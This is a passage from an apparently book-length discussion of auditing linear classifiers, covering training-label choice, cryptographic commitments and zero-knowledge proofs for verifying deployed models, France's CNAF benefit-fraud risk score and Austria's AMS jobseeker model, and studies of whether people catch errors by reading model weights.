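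### The case for disclosing the outcome and the training data

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that the law should require operators to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and let others examine and experiment with it. They distinguish the screener, which scores each person, from the trainer, which produces the screener from past data. People choose which past cases to use, which outcome to predict and which features to offer the trainer, and the screener follows mechanically from those choices. A linear classifier's weights describe only the screener.

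The outcome a screener is trained to predict can change who gets selected. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police force that wants to hire good officers. Some officers make many arrests and others build trust with the community, so a force that trains its screener to predict arrests will recruit more of the former. Kleinberg and colleagues consider labels that record human judgements especially risky. If a firm trains a screener on whom its managers hired in the past, the managers' biases become part of what the screener predicts.

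Their proposal lets an auditor test the screener by training her own model on the operator's data and checking whether it predicts the chosen outcome much better than the screener does. If it does, the operator may have sabotaged the screener or built it carelessly. With logistic regression she can also compare the weights, because the same data, features and penalty should give almost exactly the same weights. A match confirms which labels produced the classifier, and she can then ask whether that outcome was a reasonable choice.

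The training data may still lack the cases the reviewer needs. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only the women who interviewed badly. The firm's records then understate how well women in general would perform and contain no performance data for the women he rejected. This selective labels problem also affects the site whose moderators mostly checked Eastside. Kleinberg and colleagues expect solving it to require natural experiments, in which chance or an outside event affects who gets selected.

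A reviewer can work out a linear classifier's individual decisions by hand. Kleinberg and colleagues, who are also pessimistic about reading code, say that to know what an algorithm will do, "one must run it," which is too strong for this kind of model. Their argument about the outcome still applies to linear classifiers.

### When strange features give the label away

Defenders of published weights can reply that a bad label often leaves traces in them, because some features will make no sense for the stated target. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) provides good evidence for this by calculating how strongly each word influences the DCLM filter. Among the words that raise the score most are "Why", "Answer:", "Question:", "assistant.", "AI" and "ELI5", while "Posted", "Comment" and "2012" are among those that lower it most. A reviewer told only that the filter measures quality would wonder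 why "2012" lowers the score. She could also trace "ELI5" to the Reddit forum that supplied some of the labels, since it is the forum's usual abbreviation.

A filter can be useful to its operator even if its weights pick out strange words. In the same work, billion-parameter language models averaged 31.2 on a set of benchmarks after training on text the DCLM filter had selected, and 28.1 after training on randomly selected text.

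The reply is weaker for the filter that *Predictive Data Selection* proposes, which raised the average to 33.4. Its developers measured how well several existing models could predict each document. They labelled a document positive if ranking the models by these measurements gave much the same order as ranking them by benchmark results. The words "MIT", "Math", "Tolkien" and "MATLAB" raise a document's score in the resulting filter, while "COVID-19" and "Shipping" lower it, and nobody could work out from that list what the label meant.

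A wrong label can also produce a list of weights that looks normal. If the hospital's tool were linear, it would probably have positive weights on diabetes, kidney failure and heart failure, and so would a model that predicted illness. A large weight on last year's spending might make a reviewer suspicious, but people with high medical bills are often ill. The weight of 1.0 on "Eastside" would look equally plausible whether thieves really sell there or moderators searched Eastside more than other districts.

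## Checking that the classifier in use is the one reviewed

A reviewer who has the weights, a sample of messages and the training data knows a lot about the filter in the operator's files, but the site's server may run a different one. Sometimes the difference is fraudulent. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) mentions Volkswagen, which designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. More often, somebody has fixed a bug or changed a setting since the review.

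### What has to match besides the weights

In every row of this table, the live filter has the same four weights and intercept as the reviewed filter, which ignores capital letters.

| Difference in the live system | Message | Reviewed filter | Live filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is −0.4 instead of 0 | "Bike, cash only" | −0.3, pass | −0.3, flag |
| The feature code distinguishes capitals | "Cash only, collect in Eastside" | 0.2, flag | −1.0, pass |
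| The vocabulary lists "serial" and "cash" in the opposite order | "Bike in Eastside, serial number available" | −2.0, pass | 0.7, flag |
| An earlier rule exempts paying sellers | "Bike, cash only, Eastside" | 0.7, flag | no score, pass |
| A later rule flags a journalist's name | Her name and none of the four words | −2.0, pass | −2.0, flag |

On the site with groups A and B, the lower threshold alone makes the filter flag B's messages about twelve times as often.

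The last two rows show that an operator could hide an exception in the code that runs before or after scoring, where it would be harder to spot than among the weights. A reviewer therefore needs to see every step from message to decision.

The reviewer also needs to know when the classifier changes. Kroll and colleagues point out that operators regularly adjust spam filters in response to user behaviour, so a disclosed rule may be obsolete by the time anyone has analysed it. If a system learns from every new case, the disclosure is out of date immediately. Official certification doesn't necessarily help. Many American jurisdictions require certified voting software but, according to Kroll and colleagues, have often used updated, uncertified versions because of pressure to add functions or fix bugs.

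### A commitment published in advance

One remedy is a cryptographic commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope. It is a short string that a program computes from a file. Nobody can work out the contents of the file from the string, and the operator can't find a different file that fits it. For the bicycle filter, the procedure would be:

1. The operator puts the weights, intercept, threshold, vocabulary, feature code and all rules before and after the score into one file.
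2. A program computes the commitment and an opening key, which the operator keeps.
3. The operator publishes the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper, before the filter handles any messages.
4. The reviewer later receives the file and the key and checks that they fit the published commitment.

If the operator has changed the threshold in the file since publication, the check fails. Every legitimate update needs a new commitment, so the public can at least see how often the filter changes.

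Early publication also makes it harder to design a rule around particular people. Kroll and colleagues imagine a corrupt tax authority that picks the people it wants to audit, guesses what their tax returns will contain and writes a rule that would select them. This would be harder if the authority had to commit to the rule long before the returns arrived.

A commitment shows that the operator had this exact file by a certain date, but not that the server uses it. The operator could also commit to a meaningless file or claim to have lost the key. An oversight body might then assume the contents were unfavorable to the operator. American federal courts can already make a similar assumption when a party deliberately fails to preserve electronic evidence.

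### Replaying logged decisions

To check whether the server runs the disclosed filter, the reviewer needs a log of past decisions that records each message, the decision and the filter version. She runs the disclosed filter on the logged messages and compares the results. If the log contains a flag for "Bike, cash only", which the disclosed filter does not flag, something else produced that decision.

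If groups A and B are equally large, a secret threshold of −0.4 changes about 11% of all decisions, so replaying 25 random log entries gives the reviewer a 95% chance of finding a mismatch. A small sample would probably miss a rule about a single journalist, but the reviewer can replay the entire log because each decision takes only a few additions.

The log is the weak point, because an operator could run the disclosed filter on old messages and submit the results as its log, and the replay would show no discrepancy. Senders can help detect this because they know what they wrote and whether the site blocked it. If the operator has to give each sender a commitment to the message and the decision immediately, it can't rewrite the log later without contradicting those commitments.

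Random choices are also hard to check. Suppose the site also sends a random 5% of unflagged messages to a moderator. A seller whose harmless message goes to the moderator can't tell whether the computer drew it by chance or an employee picked it. Kroll and colleagues recommend that the program calculate all its random choices from one recorded number, the seed, so that a reviewer can reproduce them.

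The operator must not choose the seed, since it could use a computer to try thousands of seeds until one selects the people it wants. Kroll and colleagues suggest making the seed from a number supplied by a trusted third party, a number the operator committed to in advance, and something about the case that the operator can't alter. The operator might still reorder the cases to give particular ones the random numbers it wants, so it may have to commit to their order too.

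### Proofs about a secret filter

Replay requires the operator to show someone the filter and the messages. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a sales contractor who proves that she has paid enough tax without disclosing her prices.

Under one proposal for automated decisions, the operator makes three commitments, one each to the rule, the input and the outcome. The operator then proves that the committed rule, applied to the committed input, gives the committed outcome. If the commitment to the rule is the same in every case, the public can also see that the operator used one rule for everybody.

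Such a proof is fairly simple for a linear score because some commitment schemes let anyone add committed numbers without opening them. If the operator commits to each weight and to the intercept separately, the sender of "Bike, cash only" can combine the commitments for the intercept, "bike" and "cash". The result is a commitment to −0.3, although she can't read the number. The operator then only has to prove that the number is below the threshold. It could also prove that a particular weight is zero.

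Researchers have produced such proofs for much larger models. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, 2023) reports the first such proof for a neural network that classifies full-resolution photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Checking the proof took as little as one second.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, add a fairness certificate to each decision. The model's owner commits to the weights before deployment, which prevents it from using different models for different customers. Each customer then receives a decision, a proof that the committed model made it, and a number saying how far the other features could change before any value of the sensitive features, such as gender, could make a difference to the decision. For a linear classifier with no weight on sensitive features, this number is

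$$\frac{|\text{score} - \text{threshold}|}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}$$

If "Eastside" counted as a sensitive feature, the message "Bike, cash only, Eastside" couldn't get a certificate, because deleting the district changes the decision.

The certificate doesn't detect proxies. The filter with 200 minor words has no feature for origin, so its certificates would only measure each message's distance from the threshold, even if the 200 words together strongly favoured group B.

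FairProof is also slow. On a dataset of German loan applications, it took an average of 1.17 minutes to generate the proof for one case, although the networks had only two tiny hidden layers. At that speed, a site with 10,000 messages a day would need 195 hours of computing for each day's proofs. Customers could check a proof in seconds, and each one was only 43.5 kilobytes.

A newer system, *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025), calculates limits on a model's unfairness from its parameters, so the owner doesn't have to prove many individual predictions. It works for logistic regression and neural networks, and it produced a fairness proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

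### Proofs of training

An owner can also prove how it obtained the weights. *ZKBoost* (2026) does this for a widely used method based on decision trees. Under its definition, anyone who gives a valid proof must know a dataset and have a model that the stated training procedure produces from it. The proof reveals nothing about the dataset or the model beyond their cryptographic commitments.

Logistic regression was one of the first models for which proofs of training were practical. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early proofs of training covered logistic regression or decision trees. In 2023, Garg and colleagues published a system for logistic regression and tested it on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The proof for one pass through the data was 350 megabytes.

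Retraining takes far fewer resources than a zero-knowledge proof if the owner lets an auditor see the data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) repeated Garg and colleagues' task with an auditor who replays the training. Training and auditing together took 7 seconds and 106 kilobytes of storage, about 3,300 times less than the proof. For a linear classifier, a zero-knowledge proof is therefore worth using mainly when no outsider may see the data.

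A reviewer should check exactly what a proof establishes, because "proof of training" can mean different things. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is about large language models, an accepted proof shows that the committed model gets the claimed score, such as a loss, on stated test sequences. It doesn't show which texts the model was trained on.

Even a full proof of training doesn't show whether the training data were trustworthy. The site whose moderators mostly searched Eastside could commit to its labels, train the filter correctly and prove every step. An operator could also invent the records before committing to them. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) makes a related objection to Kroll and colleagues, that bias often comes from broader social processes outside the code, where technical tools can't prevent it. Kroll and colleagues also say that applying a rule consistently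 doesn't make it a good policy, so the disagreement is mostly about how much the tools can contribute.

### Checking a claimed error rate with the owner's help

Suppose the operator claims that 4% of the filter's decisions are wrong. Rerunning the filter on a sample takes almost no computation, but someone has to find out whether each bicycle in the sample was really stolen. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can leave most of this work to an owner she doesn't trust.

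The number of messages to evaluate depends on the gap g between the inaccuracy the auditor will accept in the claim and the inaccuracy she must be able to catch. Working alone, she must evaluate on the order of 1/g² messages. With the owner's help, she evaluates on the order of 1/g, and the owner evaluates on the order of 1/g². If g is one percentage point, the auditor evaluates roughly 100 messages and the owner 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Couteau and colleagues prove that neither number can be reduced by more than a constant factor.

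In the simplest version, the auditor chooses a sample of messages, and the owner evaluates all of them and reports every result. The auditor then checks that the reported average fits the claim and re-evaluates some of the messages, chosen at random. If the reported average differs by one percentage point from the true average for that sample, at least 1% of the reported results must be false. Re-evaluating 300 messages would then catch a false result with a probability of 95%.

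In a more elaborate version, the owner first reports only the total number of errors in the sample, then the total for each half. The auditor picks a half at random, the owner splits it again, and they repeat this until one message remains, which the auditor evaluates. If a total is false, the total for at least one of its halves must also be false, so the auditor's random choices can lead to a false report about the last message.

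If the messages have to come from real users, the auditor still has to collect on the order of 1/g² fresh ones, though she evaluates only a few. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol avoids this unless the rate is close to 0 or 1. If a public program generates artificial messages instead, the auditor needs only about 1/g of them. The owner can also do its share of the work once for any number of auditors, provided an unpredictable public number, such as a lottery result, selects the messages after the owner has fixed the model.

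An error rate measured on artificial messages can differ from the rate on real ones. If the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between artificial and real messages, the error rate for all messages can be off by up to one point. For a group that writes 5% of the artificial messages, Couteau and colleagues' bound allows the group's error rate to be off by up to 50 points.

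Judges may also disagree about what counts as an error. If the owner's judges and the auditor's disagree on 2% of messages, the auditor cannot verify the claim with a gap below four points, however much work they do. If everyone accepts the moderators' labels, the certified error rate only measures agreement with the moderators.

Couteau and colleagues assume that the owner can't change the model after seeing the sample, and any update requires a new certificate. If the owner published a commitment to the model before the audit, the auditor could check that the model didn't change after the owner saw the sample, provided she can also confirm that the owner's answers come from the committed model.

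### Inspectors and courts

An inspector at the operator's premises can compare the files on the server with the published commitment and copy the logs before anyone edits them. She may also find a rule that runs on another machine and isn't in the disclosed files. But the operator could install a different threshold the day after she leaves, so reviewers can use receipts and replay to check the classifier between visits.

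Unlike voluntary commitments, a legal power to demand the logs doesn't depend on the operator's goodwill. Kroll and colleagues envisage that if someone challenges a decision, a court could order the operator to reveal the rule and the input, under confidentiality if necessary, and check both against the commitments. Without commitments, the court could still obtain documents, but it would find it harder to tell whether they were in use when the site blocked the message.

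A public body whose weights are already open can do most of this without advanced cryptography. It could publish a commitment for each version, give people a receipt with their decision, and let an inspector replay the log. Zero-knowledge proofs become useful when the weights or the messages must stay secret even from the inspector, as in the encrypted scanners that Bowditch and colleagues designed.

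## What outsiders learned from published benefit and job-service scores

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) runs family benefits in France. Every month it calculates a risk score for each of the 13.8 million households it pays, and its local offices use the scores to choose whom to check. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, asked for the weights in 2022. CNAF published the weights of its current model in January 2026.

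### From a refused request to a published model

La Quadrature du Net (2022) requested the complete list of inputs, the categories and thresholds for each, and the coefficients with their standard errors and odds ratios. CNAF refused. Bastien Le Querrec, the group's legal officer, told Viva Magazine that the agency cited the fight against fraud. The group went to CADA, the commission that gives opinions on access to administrative documents. In December 2022, CADA decided that CNAF could withhold the current version but not the old ones. CNAF released its 2011 and 2014 versions in 2023 but blacked out some criteria it still used.

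The group could still run simulations with the old code. In November 2023 it reported that the score rose as a household accumulated signs of hardship, and that the criteria included income and receipt of the AAH, an allowance for disabled adults. If the score is linear, blacked-out features have only a limited effect on such a simulation, because their contributions cancel out when the two households being compared have the same values for them. But the simulations couldn't show where a real household would rank, and CNAF had already replaced both versions.

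In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations took CNAF to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, over its refusal to withdraw the score. Ten more organisations joined later. On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the code of a new model it had just started using. According to La Quadrature's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief to the court, CNAF still defended the secrecy of the code in its own brief five days later and didn't mention the publication.

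On 28 January, the coalition also requested the 2018 model, which CNAF was using when they sued. CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018*, a table on the agency's website, now lists that model's features and odds ratios.

### What CNAF published

CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes a logistic regression. Its label records whether a household received at least 600 euros too much over a period of at least six months. The features are categories, such as receiving more than 250 euros a month of the prime d'activité, a supplement for people on low earnings. CNAF gives each weight w as an odds ratio:

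$$\text{odds ratio} = e^{w}, \qquad \text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

An odds ratio of 2.7 corresponds to a weight of about 0.99 and multiplies the odds of an overpayment by 2.7. Each feature has a reference category with an odds ratio of 1, or a weight of 0.

CNAF built two models because it changed how people declare their income. Households that receive the prime d'activité or the RSA (the minimum-income benefit) must declare their resources every quarter. They used to fill in the forms themselves, but since March 2025 (October 2024 in five areas) CNAF has pre-filled them with data from employers and other bodies. The "manual" model, which has 17 features, covers the months before the change, and the "pre-filled" model, which has 11, covers the months since. A household's final score weights the two models by the number of months each covers, until March 2027, when the manual model no longer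 counts.

| Category | Odds ratio, manual model | Odds ratio, pre-filled model | Sampled households in this category with such an overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime d'activité under €150 a month | 1.2 | 1.5 | 22% |
| Prime d'activité €150–250 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 29% |
| Prime d'activité over €250 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 42% |
| RSA under €545 a month | 1.3 | not used | 33% |
| RSA over €560 | 1.8 | not used | 37% |
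| Two or more changes in RSA entitlement in 24 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 37% |
| All benefits together over €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 | 33% |
| A child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 | 32% |
| Partner without paid work | 1.3 | 1.3 | 29% |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Pre-filled income corrected downwards in at least two declarations, by over €150 a month on average | not used | 2.9 | 48% |

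In the whole sample, 18% of households had such an overpayment.

The odds ratios that CNAF misleadingly calls "risk multipliers" multiply the odds of an overpayment, not its probability. For example, an odds ratio of 2.7 raises a probability of 50% to 73%. The reading note under the 2018 table wrongly describes an odds ratio of 1.6 as making an overpayment 1.6 times as probable. That is roughly right for households with low probabilities but badly wrong for those near the top of the list, which are the ones CNAF checks.

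The code contains details that the note lacks. La Quadrature found in the code that the feature for a student child applies only to children over 16. The group also complains that the note doesn't explain whether "income" means one person's income or the whole household's, which makes a large difference for couples.

### What the weights confirmed

The published weights show that claiming either the RSA or the prime d'activité raises a household's score, a point previously in dispute. The amount of RSA counts only in the manual model, but the pre-filled model still gives higher scores to people who move on and off the benefit.

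The combined effect of several rows in the table is larger than the effect of any single row. For example, a hypothetical lone mother has one child, earns just below the minimum wage, and receives 700 euros of benefits in total, including 280 euros of prime d'activité. A hypothetical two-earner couple earns more than twice the minimum wage and receives under 200 euros. If both are in the reference category for everything else, her odds of an overpayment are about 21 times theirs in the manual model and about 15 times theirs in the pre-filled model.

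That calculation includes the manual model's odds ratio of 1.9 for maintenance payments from a separated parent. The 1.9 applies equally to households that declare such payments and to those that declare having none, so the lone mother gets it whether or not the father pays. Only households to which the question doesn't apply, 45% of the sample, have an odds ratio of 1. La Quadrature lists the feature as discrimination by family situation, but since the question is on the quarterly forms for the RSA and the prime d'activité, the feature seems mostly to record who has to fill in those forms.

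Outsiders can also confirm from the list of features that CNAF's 2026 model doesn't use nationality, sex, address, earlier checks, disputes or how often someone contacts the agency. Most of these exclusions were new. The 2018 model gave claimants from outside the EU an odds ratio of 1.6 compared with French claimants, single-parent families 1.7 compared with couples with children, and claimants with a legal dispute in the past year 3.3. It also used the share of low-income claimants in the area.

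The technology site Clubic concluded that merely having a certain origin can't influence the new score. This is true of the direct effect, but as with the bicycle filter's two groups of users, it doesn't mean that people of different origins get similar scores.

In the 2018 model, receiving the AAH lowered the scores of the largest group of recipients (odds ratio 0.5) and raised those of a much smaller group whose payments were suspended (1.6). This complicates La Quadrature's earlier finding that the old versions targeted people on the AAH. The 2026 model doesn't use the benefit. CNAF had been prepared to keep it because the benefit rules could have justified doing so, but it dropped out during statistical selection.

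### Why these benefits raise the score

CNAF argues in its defence that the prime d'activité requires frequent declarations of many kinds of income, and that people often misunderstand what to declare. Larger benefits also make it easier to meet the label's definition. A household on 50 euros a month would have to receive the whole amount in error for a year to reach 600 euros.

Comparing the two models provides some evidence that confusing forms cause the overpayments, though the weights can't confirm it. CNAF built the pre-filled model to leave out errors that pre-filling should prevent, and in that model the effect of receiving the highest amounts of prime d'activité is roughly half as large. In the manual model, these households have an odds ratio of 2.7, which is multiplied by 1.9 because they fill in the forms, for a total of 5.1. The pre-filled model has no form-filling feature, and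 its odds ratio for the highest amounts is 2.6. This drop is only CNAF's estimate from data collected before the reform. CNAF has since used the new forms for a year and reports that people approve 96% of declarations without asking for changes.

Some of CNAF's other explanations show how easy it is to read too much into a weight. Households with an RSA support plan have an odds ratio of 0.9, which CNAF attributes to their regular contact with the agency. Yet 30% of them had a long and large overpayment, compared with 17% of other households. The odds ratio can still be below 1 because the weight compares them with households that are similar in every other feature, mainly other RSA recipients. But only about 240 of the 12,000 sampled households had such a plan. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 95% interval of 0.7 to 1.2 for the odds ratio, so the apparent effect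 of the plan may be due to chance. CNAF's annex doesn't include the standard errors that La Quadrature asked for in 2022.

Family allowances show the same reversal. Among households receiving more than 525 euros a month in family allowances, 29% had an overpayment of this kind, compared with 19% of households receiving none, but the odds ratio is 0.8. These are large families, and the features for their other benefits already raise their scores.

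La Quadrature doesn't deny the correlation. According to Clubic, it argues that a score that targets the benefits with the most declarations targets the poorest households, because their entitlements are the most complicated to calculate. CNAF accepts that the score selects low-income households more often than rich ones. It adds that households with no income are selected less often than those with a little, and would face more checks if CNAF chose at random. The income weights alone don't produce this difference, because having no income and earning under 0.4 of the minimum wage both have an odds ratio of 1. The difference would have to come from other features, such as the prime d'activité, which goes to people with earnings.

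### Direct and indirect discrimination

French law prohibits discrimination on 26 grounds, including family situation and economic vulnerability. La Quadrature argues that the score discriminates directly whenever a category related to one of these grounds has an odds ratio above 1. CNAF replies that it needs the same information to calculate benefits. La Quadrature answers that using someone's family situation to calculate their benefits doesn't treat them worse, but using it to select them for a check does.

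Whether a category's odds ratio exceeds 1 depends partly on which category is the reference, a choice that doesn't affect anyone's score. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with members of its ethics committee, discusses a feature for the employment of a claimant and partner. This feature puts 98% of single-parent families in the category "other situations". According to the minutes, this category carries no extra risk because its odds ratio is 1, but it is 1 only because CNAF made the category the reference. Two-earner couples have an odds ratio of 0.8, so if they were the reference, "other situations" would have 1.25. The intercept would change to keep every household's score the same. La Quadrature's test has the same weakness, since CNAF could pass it by choosing the highest-risk category of every feature as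 the reference.

Evidence about indirect discrimination came from an October 2025 study in which CNAF's statisticians compared the highest-scoring 5% of households with all claimants in 2024. La Quadrature obtained the study and gave it to the court. Under both the 2018 model and the new one, single-parent families, especially those headed by women, were overrepresented in the top 5%, as were households with a member from outside the EU. The new model uses neither nationality nor sex as a feature.

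The figures for single-parent families in the committee minutes are the most detailed:

| Group of households | Share who are single-parent families |
|---|---|
| All households CNAF pays | about 16% |
| Households with a long and large overpayment | 27% |
| Top 5% of scores, 2018 model and manual model | 43% |
| Top 5% of scores, pre-filled model | 40% |
| Top 1% of scores, 2018 model | 49% |

The 16% follows from the other published figures, since 31% of these families have such an overpayment compared with 18% of all households. Their share of the top scores is well above their share of the overpayments. Any ranking by risk concentrates a higher-risk group at the top, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the model exaggerates their risk. To test that, a reviewer would need to know whether checks on high-scoring single parents find overpayments as often as checks on other high scorers.

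CNAF told the court that its study was not reliable or significant. La Quadrature replied that the study covered every claimant, so sampling error couldn't explain the result. The group also argued that the top 5% of scores must include nearly everyone selected for a check by score, because such checks reached only about 1.9% of households in 2021. The committee minutes support this argument, since CNAF said there that the great majority of households it checks are in the top 5%.

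The Défenseur des droits, France's independent equality and rights authority, gave the court its opinion in October 2025, before any outsider had the current weights. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* quotes the unpublished opinion as finding that a presumption of indirect discrimination "seems established". Le Querrec explains that this shifts the burden of proof to CNAF, which in the authority's view had not met it. He adds that the coalition put indirect discrimination first because the claim would still hold if the criteria changed.

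The weights don't show how far the score determines who is checked. That matters under EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be such a decision. CNAF says its inspectors also use other information and plan their visits to save travel. According to the minutes, staff see files in order of score and check almost all of the top 1%, but under the 2018 model 37% of files with a score of 0.9 or more went a year without a check.

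According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the coalition expected a public hearing in spring 2026 and wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU court. No judgment seems to have appeared yet.

### What the missing training data would settle

La Quadrature objects that CNAF published the code without the data it trained the model on. CNAF says it used 12,000 households that inspectors had chosen at random, 6,000 in 2022 and 6,000 in 2023. France's national audit office reviews whether this sample is representative. If this description is correct, the data doesn't have the sampling bias of the classified-ads site, whose moderators searched mostly in one district.

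The annex allows a modest check on this. It gives each category's share of households and the percentage of those households that had an overpayment. Weighted by the shares, these percentages should average 18%. The four categories average 17.5% for the prime d'activité and 17.9% for the RSA, which is as close as the rounding allows. But invented data could also pass this test, and the percentages don't show how inspectors decided what counted as an overpayment.

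With the individual records, outsiders could also test CNAF's choice of label by building models with different ones. The label ignores underpayments, although they account for a quarter of the money corrected through checks. CNAF justifies this by estimating that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. Members of the ethics committee asked how the results would change if the label's minimum overpayment were 1,000 euros, and CNAF answered that building another model would take a disproportionate amount of work.

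### The Austrian job-service model

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, had a similar dispute over a published weight. It planned to use logistic regression to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work, and to concentrate its support on the middle group. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) set out the method well before the planned launch. Its weights included −0.14 for women, −0.15 for care duties, −0.67 for a health impairment and −0.70 for people aged 50 or over. Care duties counted only for women, so the model put the odds for a woman with care duties at 0.75 times those for an otherwise identical man, whether or not he had care duties too.

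Critics such as Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), argued that the model would carry past discrimination into decisions about support. The AMS replied that the weights only described existing disadvantages in the labour market. Both sides accepted the −0.14 weight, but its effect on a particular woman depends on her other features. It could move her from the top group to the middle, where she would get more help, or from the middle to the bottom, where she would get less. A reviewer would need the scores of real jobseekers to know which happened more often.

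The AMS used many variants of the model, including some for people with gaps in their employment records, but published the weights of only a few. It also released little about how often the model was wrong for particular groups.

The legal dispute over Austria's system concerned other questions. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020 for lack of a legal basis, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court, citing the SCHUFA ruling, overturned that judgment and sent the case back to establish how far the scores would determine what counsellors did.

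### Does publication help people game a score?

CNAF originally justified secrecy by saying that publication would help people cheat. People could indeed have manipulated some inputs to the 2018 model. Households that had sent in new bank details one to five months earlier had an odds ratio of 0.5, so anyone who knew this could have halved the odds the model assigned them by sending a form every few months. Undelivered letters and the number of documents sent online also affected the score.

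CNAF excluded data on behaviour from the 2026 model for ethical reasons, which also made the model harder to manipulate. Most of the remaining features come from the agency's own payment records or from facts that also determine the benefit. A household can't lower its prime d'activité feature without giving up some of that benefit. Hiding a child's job or a partner's income might affect the score, but that is the kind of false declaration CNAF wants to find.

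The clearest exception is the feature for corrections to pre-filled income. Someone who always reduced the figure by slightly less than 150 euros a month would avoid the odds ratio of 2.9. Publication could also deter honest claimants from correcting a pre-filled income that is too high, because they fear a check. Since CNAF intends to keep the weights fixed for several years, any trick that works will keep working during that time.

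How much this matters depends on how many people are trying to cheat. Only 7% of the checks that the score prompted in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud. Knowing which situations lead to mistakes could help the other people who were checked, and CNAF plans to use the model to prevent overpayments. The members of the ethics committee worried that publishing figures on single parents' errors could revive old suspicions that these parents lie about living alone.

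CNAF could detect gaming to some extent, because it still checks 6,000 households a year at random and plans to compare the results of score-based and random checks. If the score's advantage shrank faster than changes in the benefit rules could explain, gaming would be one possible cause. Until such figures are available, the French case shows that an agency was willing to risk gaming, and that removing features people can easily manipulate reduces that risk. The Austrian case adds little, since jobseekers can't change their age or sex to improve a score.

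### Which claims outsiders could settle

| Claim | Evidence needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the RSA or the prime d'activité raises the French score | Weights | Confirmed, though the amount of RSA counts only in the manual model |
| Nationality, sex and address have no direct effect in the 2026 model | Full list of features and the code that computes them | Confirmed for the published model; showing that CNAF's computers run it takes other evidence |
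| The 2018 model scored nationality | Its list of features | Confirmed, with an odds ratio of 1.6 for non-EU claimants |
| The new score puts some protected groups at the top more often | Scores of households whose group is known | Confirmed by CNAF's internal study; the legal consequences are for the Conseil d'État |
| Frequent declarations cause the extra overpayments | Reasons for individual errors | Plausible, with some support from the comparison of the two models |
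| The training sample was random and correctly labelled | Training data and inspection records | Open; the published percentages are consistent with each other |
| The score decides who is checked | Records of checks | Nearly so for the top 1%, less clear below that |
| The Austrian model lowers women's scores | Weights | Confirmed for the published variant |
| The Austrian model reduces the support women get | Jobseekers' scores and counsellors' decisions | Open |
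| Publication leads to gaming | Overpayments among low-scoring households before and after publication | Open |

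## Whether people and language models catch faults by reading weights

When CNAF published its weights, La Quadrature du Net already suspected that the score targeted poor households, so it knew which odds ratios to look up. Other reviewers will know less. For example, an overseer who receives the bicycle filter's weights may not know what is wrong with the filter, or whether anything is. Researchers have tested what people do with visible weights, but most participants were online workers or students, and few were asked to find faults. In two studies from November 2026, language models read the weights.

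### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. A linear regression helped them. It adds up weighted features as a linear classifier does, but its result is a price and there is no threshold. The participants were Americans who do small paid tasks on the website Mechanical Turk. Some saw a model with two features and others a model with eight, and in each case the weights were either visible or hidden. The smaller model was

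$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The larger model kept these numbers and added six more weights. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models gave the same price for all but one of them after rounding. Differences in behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others practised on ten apartments. Then, for each of twelve new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Of these four groups, people who saw two weights were best at guessing the model's output, and people who saw eight were worst, behind those who saw no weights. One of the eight weights, on the total number of rooms, was negative to correct for the overlap with bedrooms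 and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think this weight may have confused people.

The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice a large mistake. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment. The smaller model predicted $1.19 million for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the other apartment, which had three bathrooms, and both models priced it at about $1.5 million.

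Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting these mistakes. On the invented apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the excessive price than people who didn't. On the real apartment, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction, but people who saw the weights made larger errors about the actual price. People with no model did better on that apartment than people with one. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices a tenth as high, gave nearly the same results.

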